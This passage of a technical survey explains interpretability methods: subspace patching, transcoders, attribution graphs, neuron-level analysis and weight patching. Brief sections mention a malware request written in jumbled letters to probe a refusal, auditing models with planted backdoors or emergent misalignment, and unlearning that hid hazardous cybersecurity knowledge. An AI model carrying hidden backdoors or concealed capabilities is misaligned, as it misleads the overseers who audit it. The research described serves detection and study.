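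5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the difference, leaving the model's own weights alone, and repeat over many pairs.

With $m$ a vector that has 1 in the first $k$ places and 0 elsewhere, the swap in step 3 is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big[(1-m)\odot R h_b + m \odot R h_s\big].$$

Ordinary patching is the case in which $m$ contains only ones, so the whole activation changes.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on two tasks, one about equality and one about lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's). In both, it found a subspace that perfectly matched the hypothesised variable. But the entailment subspace consisted of smaller representations of the individual words, while the equality subspace did not break down in this way. A subspace can therefore pass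 the test without being the most basic description of what the model computes.

The original method requires a manual search over $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed this step in its study of the language model Alpaca by replacing the ones and zeros in $m$ with values between 0 and 1 and training them along with the rotation.

The main objection to training the search is that it may make the search too powerful. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that swapping a learned subspace can produce the predicted output by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on the source prompt and −1 on the base prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Swapping either coordinate on its own doesn't change the output, but a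 trained search can choose the diagonal direction between them. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1), so the swap moves the base activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, although this coordinate never carried the variable.

Subspace patching can easily give misleading results in MLP blocks. If a block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues reported misleading results in indirect object identification and factual recall.

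One check is to split the learned direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, then patch only the first. In the example, this has no effect, which reveals the problem. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this standard. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Their reply makes failing the check a weaker reason to reject a subspace, but a successful swap is still not sufficient evidence for one. A researcher can also compare the patched activation with those that ordinary prompts produce. In the example, the patched activation (0, 1) matches neither of the two ordinary values.

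### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis before it starts, and it finds one variable at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions without being told what to look for. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

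ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. A common training objective is to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term rewards an accurate copy and the second penalises having many features active at once. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. To test its effect, they ablate it.

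Autoencoder features work well for a single place in the model but make it hard to trace a computation through an MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an autoencoder feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the connection between a feature before the block and one after it depends on the state of all those neurons.

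A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole block. It takes the block's input and predicts the block's output, again through a long list of features of which only a few are active. Feature $i$ reads from the stream along one direction, its encoder $e_i$, and writes along another, its decoder $d_i$. Through the residual stream, its direct contribution to the input of a later feature $j$ is

$$f_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

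The dot product is the same for every prompt, and only $f_i$ varies. If $f_i$ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 1.5 to the input of feature $j$.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt and the strength of each connection between them. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

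The first step is to build a replacement model, in which transcoder features take the place of the MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations in layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

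Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs, because one feature can stand for a signal that many layers repeat. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model contains that loop, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

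Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts, which covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

A replacement that disagrees with the original model half the time is a poor guide to any one prompt, so the researchers correct it for the prompt under study. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and they add an error term to each MLP output equal to the difference between the true output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected replacement matches the original exactly on this prompt, but it does so by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

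With attention and normalisation frozen, the connections between features are linear. The strength of the connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all linear routes between them, including routes through attention heads. The strengths of a feature's incoming connections add up to its input before the nonlinearity. Error terms appear in the graph too, with outgoing connections but no incoming ones, since nothing explains where they come from.

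Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the graph needs pruning. The method takes the absolute values of the connections and rescales them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. With $A$ for the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other through routes of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

If a token supplies half of a feature's input and that feature supplies 80% of an answer's input, the token's influence through that feature is 0.4. Keeping only the nodes and connections that most influence the answer usually leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand, such as three that respond to the word "Digital".

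The last step is to test the graph on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features, often by setting each to the negative of its normal value, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Across pairs of features, the graph's value for the earlier feature's influence on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. One layer after a change, the corrected replacement model's response had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original model's, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

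### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several calculations running in parallel. For the last digits, a feature for a number ending in 6 and another for a number ending in 9 feed a third that responds to the combination and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features track the rough size of the numbers and promote sums near 92, and together all these features give 95.

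Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit calculation but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiment is good evidence that the two calculations are partly separate, but weaker evidence for how each one works, because the interventions froze the attention weights and gave features negative values that they never take in normal use.

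### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, and their published case studies come from the prompts where the method worked.

Many of the failures result from freezing attention. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Older methods such as path patching can find the reason. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. In July 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up method that explains attention patterns through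 interactions between features and adds them to the graphs.

Error terms can also make up most of a graph. When a user wrote a request for malware in jumbled letters and capitals, almost every node on the jumbled words was an error term, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from. Graphs also normally leave out features that are inactive because something suppressed them. To study why a model answers some questions and declines others, they had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focus on the features active in at least one of the two.

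Feature labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5, because of the texts in which it was active. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that were active when a model named the colour of grass and promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's later connections led to web colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

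Goel and colleagues then tested whether such connections help to predict a feature's effect. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the model's ranking scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that activated each feature. Adding the words the feature promotes and its later connections improved the score to 0.355, but reading a feature's description was still a poor substitute for intervening on it.

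### The return to neurons

A dictionary of features takes a lot of computing to train and introduces errors of its own. Neurons need no extra training, and the case for using them became much stronger in 2026. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders substantially outperformed neurons whose weak activations were set to zero. *MIB*, however, found autoencoder features no better than neurons for locating the variables a model uses. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that circuits made of MLP neurons could be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features.

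*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested how few neuron activations a model needs. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP blocks into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

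This means that a researcher tracing one prompt can ignore most activations with only a small average increase in loss. The other 92.2% of neurons aren't useless, since a neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next. The remaining 7.8% may still be a large number. If a layer used 4,000 neurons for a token, it would be 312 neurons in that layer alone. A small average increase in loss can also hide greater damage to a rare ability.

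Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron from experiments. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. A harder test used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the predictions for the true values repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most that any such substitution could repair. Most neurons had only one role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. These results show that neurons can be usable units in a large current model, but they don't show that neurons are better than features learned from the same model, because the tests covered only neurons.

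In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) addressed three standing objections to using neurons as units of analysis. They examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. A neuron writes along a fixed direction, its column of the matrix $W_2$, and only the size and sign of its contribution change. To translate that direction into words, they used the Jacobian lens, which averages gradients over many token positions to estimate how a vector in a middle layer affects the model's later predictions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, so the lens's readings are approximate.

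The most familiar objection to tracing behaviour to neurons is that a single neuron can fire on unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John", a name that an existing automatic description of when it fires did not mention. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's effect on the output is therefore easier to interpret than its list of inputs suggests, but a researcher who wants to know why the neuron fired must still work out which of its unrelated triggers was responsible.

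Another objection is that neurons in different layers are hard to compare because representations change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. A trace of a fact through neurons may therefore be readable but long. Learned features could still give a shorter account by combining several neurons into one unit.

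Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and disputes that superposition causes polysemantic neurons. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% had no explanation yet. A 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and tools, and Cammarata notes that the new figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

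### Neurons and transcoder features compared

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made the most direct comparison of neurons with transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They kept only the strongest neurons in each layer, typically about 50 to 64 per token, and counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

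| Test | Strongest neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions when they replace an MLP | Better, after training one extra matrix | Worse |
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Worse | Better |
| Being interpretable at their strongest activations | About equal | About equal |
| Being interpretable across all activations | Worse | Better |
| Classifying text on 113 tasks | Equal or better | Equal or worse |
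| Having a unit that fires on a chosen two-word phrase | Close to 0% of phrases | 75.6% of phrases |

Without the extra matrix, the neurons preserved the model's predictions badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. Adding it made them better than transcoders at preserving predictions, even though they still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's behaviour.

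Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of more than about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size, but they were rare in early layers.

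Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how a transcoder and the MLP it imitates respond to small changes in their input, and found that the copies accounted for most of the similarity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the copies alone, but only 0.05 for all the other features. This is a serious problem for causal tracing because an attribution graph follows the transcoder's computation from input to output. A feature that reconstructs the output accurately but responds to the wrong inputs will produce misleading connections in the graph.

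Many of the other features also depend on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, most features in one had no close match in the other. About 22,000 of a million features recurred, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons.

Transcoders still have uses. Three neurons in Gemma 3 4B that respond to the Russian word for "red" also respond to unrelated things, but transcoder features that mix two to four neurons isolate the colour. The evidence against transcoders is also limited, because it comes from 13 single-layer transcoders on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, while the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku used cross-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined only two cross-layer transcoders, and their preliminary results suggest that the connections across layers may not match the original computation either.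 They recommend against using transcoders at all in practice for mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading open models.

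## Tracing behaviour to the weights

Researchers identify important heads, neurons and features by their activations, which exist only while the model processes an input. Training stores a capability in the weights, and those weights can be in a different component from the one whose activations look important. Suppose an MLP in layer 3 detects an instruction to write in capital letters, and a head in layer 15 copies that result to the last token. Patching the head's output may fully restore the behaviour, although the head's weights have nothing to do with capital letters and would relay any other instruction just as well. The head is the right component to name when explaining how information flows on this prompt, but a researcher who wants to change or remove the capability may need to edit the MLP.

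### Why tracing is a poor guide to editing

Meng and colleagues edited facts in the layers that their traces had picked out. Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a stronger trace at a layer predicts a better edit there. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and each of nine layers, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers. They then edited a single layer with ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, which alters the output matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. With $p$ for the probability of the false answer, they scored an edit by

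$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

At layer 6, the default layer for editing GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing scores, and adding trace strength raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

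This is partly a ceiling effect. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for a trace to predict. The high scores are also a problem for the many studies that check a proposed location by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence that the location was right.

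The mismatch between tracing and editing explains some of this result, but not most of it. Tracing restores a true answer on a noisy prompt, while editing writes a false answer for a clean one. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, including one close to tracing, in which they edited the weights to produce the true answer from a noisy prompt. On that task, traces did correlate with editing success, but they explained only a small part of it, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the trace.

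Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, describe the relay problem, in which a component matters because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components, not because its own weights hold the capability. The additive residual stream suggests that editing a block can also change the model's answer even if the old answer came from elsewhere, because the edited block can add a new answer strong enough to outweigh the old one.

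### Copying weights from one model to another

Sun and colleagues propose weight patching, which tests the weights directly. It requires a base model and a further-trained version with the same architecture. Sun and colleagues used Llama base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The researcher copies one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, runs the base model on an unchanged prompt, and measures how far its behaviour moves towards that of the tuned model.

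For an MLP neuron, they copy all its weights: two columns of input weights, called gate and up, and one row of output weights. Llama's MLP blocks multiply the results of the two input columns to get the neuron's activation. For an attention head, they copy only the query and output matrices, because in many models several heads share keys and values.

Following an instruction affects a whole reply, so a logit difference at one token is too narrow a measure. Sun and colleagues instead measure whether the model has formed an internal signal for the instruction. They build this yardstick in three steps:

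1. Run the tuned model on prompts that contain an instruction, such as to write in capitals, and on the same prompts without it.
2. At each layer, average the difference between the two residual streams at one chosen position. This gives a vector $v$.
3. Add $v$ to the base model's residual stream at each layer in turn, and keep the layer where this does most to make the base model follow the instruction.

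The yardstick $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between $v$ and the residual stream of model $M$ at that layer on prompt $x$. The score for a component $c$ is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close:

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{tuned}},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}\right].$$

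If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after copying one neuron, that neuron recovers 20% of the gap.

Testing every neuron exactly takes too long, so they also use the weight version of attribution patching. With $\theta$ for the weights and the sum running over the weights that belong to $c$, the estimated change in the yardstick is

$$\hat\Delta_c = \sum_{p \in c} \big(\theta_p^{\text{tuned}} - \theta_p^{\text{base}}\big)\, \frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

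Dividing this by the same gap gives the estimated score. A weight scores highly if tuning changed it a lot and the yardstick is sensitive to that change.

### Three stages of instruction following

Sun and colleagues studied six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or including a title. They left out the other IFEval tasks because the vectors for those were too weak to use as a standard for comparison. Their main example was Llama-3.2-3B writing in capitals.

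For comparison, they also copied activations from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt. This mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mostly picked out neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model brought back little of it. Ablating the early neurons destroyed the behaviour, and restoring them recovered much more of it than restoring the heads did.

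These results led to a three-stage account:

- **Early neurons** create the signal that the instruction applies. They work collectively: no single neuron is decisive, but ablating a fairly small set can make the behaviour collapse abruptly.
- **Middle-layer heads** gather the signal and pass it on. In the tuned model, they attend to the words of the instruction far more than the same heads do in the base model.
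- **Later neurons** turn the signal into output. Their effects are closer to additive, and their contributions are easier to read as words.

The evidence for the last two stages comes from activations and ablation as well as weights. To connect the first two, Sun and colleagues traced back from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons whose weight changes best supplied each head's input. On average across tasks, 34% to 37% of these neurons were also on the list from weight patching, depending on the model. This is not an independent check, because both lists depend on the same weight changes and the same measure. The comparison between heads and neurons is also uneven, because the method never copies a head's key or value weights. A head that tuning changed mainly through those weights would look unimportant.

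The practical results are stronger support. Copying only the highest-scoring 5% of heads and neurons into the base model recovered a substantial part of the tuned model's performance, and components chosen by weight patching worked better than those chosen by activation patching. The scores also guided the merging of models with different specialities, where each model was given more influence over the components that mattered most for its speciality. Merging a coding model with an instruction-following model this way gave 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for a plain average of the weights. The scores therefore helped to decide which weights to change, unlike the traces of facts in GPT-J.

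The estimate matches exact weight patching more closely for some types of unit and model sizes than for others. The table compares the two methods on the 20 highest-ranked heads and the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, averaged over the six tasks. The times are for three consumer graphics cards.

| Model | Unit | Exact test | Estimate | Top-ranked units in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Heads | 6 minutes | 4 seconds | 66% |
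| Llama-3.1-8B | Heads | 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | Heads | 52 minutes | 16 seconds | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Neurons | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | Neurons | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

The exact test is fast enough for heads that a researcher hardly needs the estimate. Only the estimate is practical for neurons in the largest model, but it misses about half of the most important neurons.

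Weight patching also explains only the difference between two models. If instruction following depends on a component that the base model already has and that tuning leaves unchanged, copying that component's weights has no effect, so the component scores zero.

### Copying activations between the same two models

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, studies similar pairs of models with cross-model activation patching, the same kind of comparison that Sun and colleagues ran alongside their weight test. Both models process the same input, and the researcher copies activations from the fine-tuned model, the specialist, into the base model. Specialist mediators are the components through which the specialist's improvement flows. For a set of components $S$, the recovery is

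$$\rho(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\psi(P_S)] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(f_0)]}{\mathbb{E}[\psi(f_e)] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(f_0)]},$$

where $f_0$ is the base model, $f_e$ the specialist, $P_S$ the base model with the specialist's activations in $S$, and $\psi$ the score on the task.

If fine-tuning changed the computations of only the components in a set $T$, patching all their outputs from the specialist into the base model reproduces the specialist exactly on every input. Each unchanged component then receives the same input as in the specialist and computes the same output, all the way to the logits. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight at least slightly, so patching a small set of components can recover the specialist only approximately.

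Scores for single components don't show how much a set of them will recover. In Asiaee's example chain, $u$ feeds $v$, $v$ feeds $z$, and the score is $z$. If each step copies the previous value and fine-tuning raised $u$ by 1, then $v$ is also higher by 1 in the specialist.

| Patch | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| $u$ alone | 1 |
| $v$ alone | 1 |
| Sum of the two single scores | 2 |
| $u$ and $v$ together | 1 |

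Patching both raises the score by only 1 because the patch on $v$ overwrites whatever $u$ sends through it. Adding the single scores would count the same change twice, so Asiaee uses them only to rank components and measures the recovery of the highest-ranked ones together. The two kinds of patching also give different results on this chain. The weights of $v$ are the same in both models, so copying them would change nothing, and weight patching would attribute the whole effect to $u$.

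The main experiments fine-tuned Pythia-410M on three sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects (MMLU) and biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe (PubMedQA). The candidates were 384 heads and 24 MLP blocks. The score was the model's average log-probability for the tokens of the reference answer, including the end-of-text token.

| Task | Recovery with 3 components | With 5 | With 16 | Share of the gain from the end-of-text token |
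|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22% | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| MMLU | 74% | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| PubMedQA | 92% | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |

Recovery can exceed 100% because the mixture of two models sometimes outscores the specialist. In Pythia-1.4B, five components recovered 94% of the gain on PubMedQA, although Asiaee trained only one specialist of that size.

The last column of the table weakens the case that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a few places, even though five of 408 components recovered over 90% of the gain. On MMLU, most of the gain came from learning to stop after the answer, and the specialist's accuracy was 24%, about the same as guessing. On PubMedQA, the specialist answered yes to 99.7% of the questions and did no better than always choosing the most common answer. The five components mostly carried an answer format and a habit of answering yes. The gain was spread most widely on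 the mathematics task, where the end-of-text token hardly mattered. Most of the highest-ranked components were also whole MLP blocks, and five of those make up a fifth of all the MLP blocks in the model.

The method did identify the right components when Asiaee knew them in advance. In a small artificial transformer, Asiaee fine-tuned three chosen heads and added decoys whose activations changed a lot but barely affected the output. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the three heads, patching scored 0.80, while ranking heads by how much their activations changed scored 0.48.

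### Finding a component is not enough to retrain it

If a few components carry the specialist's gain, training only the parts of the model around them might reproduce it efficiently. Asiaee tested this with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small update, called an adapter, to selected matrices. Within each comparison, the adapters had the same number of trainable weights but updated different layers. The table gives the average error on test questions.

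| Layers updated | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Chosen at random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| All, with smaller updates | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

Layers chosen by patching did worse than random layers on GSM8K. They did slightly better on the other two tasks, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

A patch inserts the right activation while the model runs, but an adapter has to produce that activation through its own weights, for every input. Asiaee expresses this as a bound. Suppose the outputs of the patched model differ from the specialist's by $\delta$ on average, and some adapter in the chosen layers can imitate the patched model to within $\varepsilon$. The error $R$ of that adapter then satisfies

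$$R_{\text{adapter}} \le R_{\text{specialist}} + L\,(\delta + \varepsilon),$$

where $L$ limits how fast the error can change with the outputs. Patching can make $\delta$ small but gives no information about $\varepsilon$, and training may not find the best adapter even if it exists. Asiaee did not measure either quantity, so the bound explains how location and trainability can come apart without showing which gap was responsible. The experiment was also a weak test of localisation. It chose layers by their attention heads alone, although the most important components were mostly MLP blocks, and LoRA then updated those whole layers.

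### Comparing every neuron before and after fine-tuning

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare a fine-tuned model with its base version one neuron at a time. Because a neuron always writes along one direction, a researcher can check whether fine-tuning changed that direction or changed when the neuron fires. They study models with planted backdoors, models that became broadly harmful after narrow training (emergent misalignment), and models that picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs (subliminal learning). They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining.

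That fits a weight-patching result from Sun and colleagues. Ranking neurons by their input weights alone (gate or up) agreed well with ranking them by all their weights, while ranking them by output weights alone agreed much less. In both analyses, the important changes seem to lie more in what makes a neuron fire than in what it writes. The analyses used different models and kinds of fine-tuning, so their agreement is only suggestive.

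The comparison also helped auditors find hidden behaviours from the weights. In models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, it indicated that most of the unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A drop in test scores after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the weights no longer hold a capability. However, models fine-tuned on one narrow subject tend to have unusually obvious traces of it in their activations, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes these traces. Finding what changed may be harder after the broad training that turns a base model into an assistant.

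### Splitting the weights into parts

All of these comparisons need a second model. Parameter decomposition works on a single one, by splitting its weights into parts that each perform one function. The matrix below has at least two possible splits:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

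Suppose the model only ever receives multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1) as inputs. In the first split, each input activates only one part, while in the second, every input activates both. Both splits add up to the same weights, but the first better describes what the matrix does on these inputs.

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition searches for splits of this kind across a whole network. It has three aims, as summarised in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). The parts should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be active on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning it spans few matrices and few directions. A later version, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses parts that each read along one direction and write along one direction, as both parts do in either split above. It learns how much each part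 matters on each input by ablating parts at random, which makes it more robust and easier to scale. Researchers have since extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2.

The parts can cross the boundaries between heads, layers and neurons, which is an advantage if the model's real units do too. But GPT-2 is far smaller than current models, and a clean split of the weights would not by itself show how the parts work together. Turner and colleagues expect the interference that affects connections between features to affect connections between the parts as well.

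### Training a model with few weights

Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to interpret. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, then used a learned mask to find a small circuit for each task. Models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to interpret but less capable, and increasing model size improved this trade-off.

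These models have so few connections that researchers can study them individually. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have built Weightpedia, a reference for interpreting single weights in one of these models, which OpenAI had trained on Python code. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, added automatic labels for the same model's neurons, such as "for loop and its iterable". Its developers first had to simplify an existing Python dataset, because ordinary comments and variable names contained words the model had never seen in training and gave uninterpretable results. The model is interpretable partly because it was trained on a very narrow range of text.

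Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, which found that the small circuits can be unfaithful to what the model computes. The smallest circuit that still does the task may do it differently from the full model. Even a perfect result would explain only a model built for the purpose, and a researcher tracing a behaviour in an existing model would still have to show that that model works the same way.

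### Large weights that do nothing useful

The most direct way to read an ordinary model's weights is to compute its virtual weights. A virtual weight is the fixed strength of a direct connection, such as the dot product of one transcoder feature's decoder with a later feature's encoder. Superposition makes virtual weights misleading. In the earlier example of three concepts stored in two neurons, the directions for concepts 1 and 2 had a dot product of −0.5. A later feature that reads concept 2 along its direction therefore has a virtual weight of −0.5 from concept 1, even if the two concepts never occur in the same text.

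Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied connections like this in artificial examples. They regard interference as a central obstacle to describing a whole model rather than its behaviour on one prompt. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid it, since these graphs include only features active together on the prompt.

Turner and colleagues then looked for interference in a real language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects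 the output.

They measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises, on average, when they ablate it, so harmful weights have negative values. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists what the virtual weight adds to each logit, and the variance is taken over tokens in proportion to their probability $p$. A virtual weight that adds 2 to the logit of one token has an effectiveness of 0.5 if the token's probability is 50%, but only 0.002 if it is 0.1%. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other paths have already made its token very unlikely. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up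 to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

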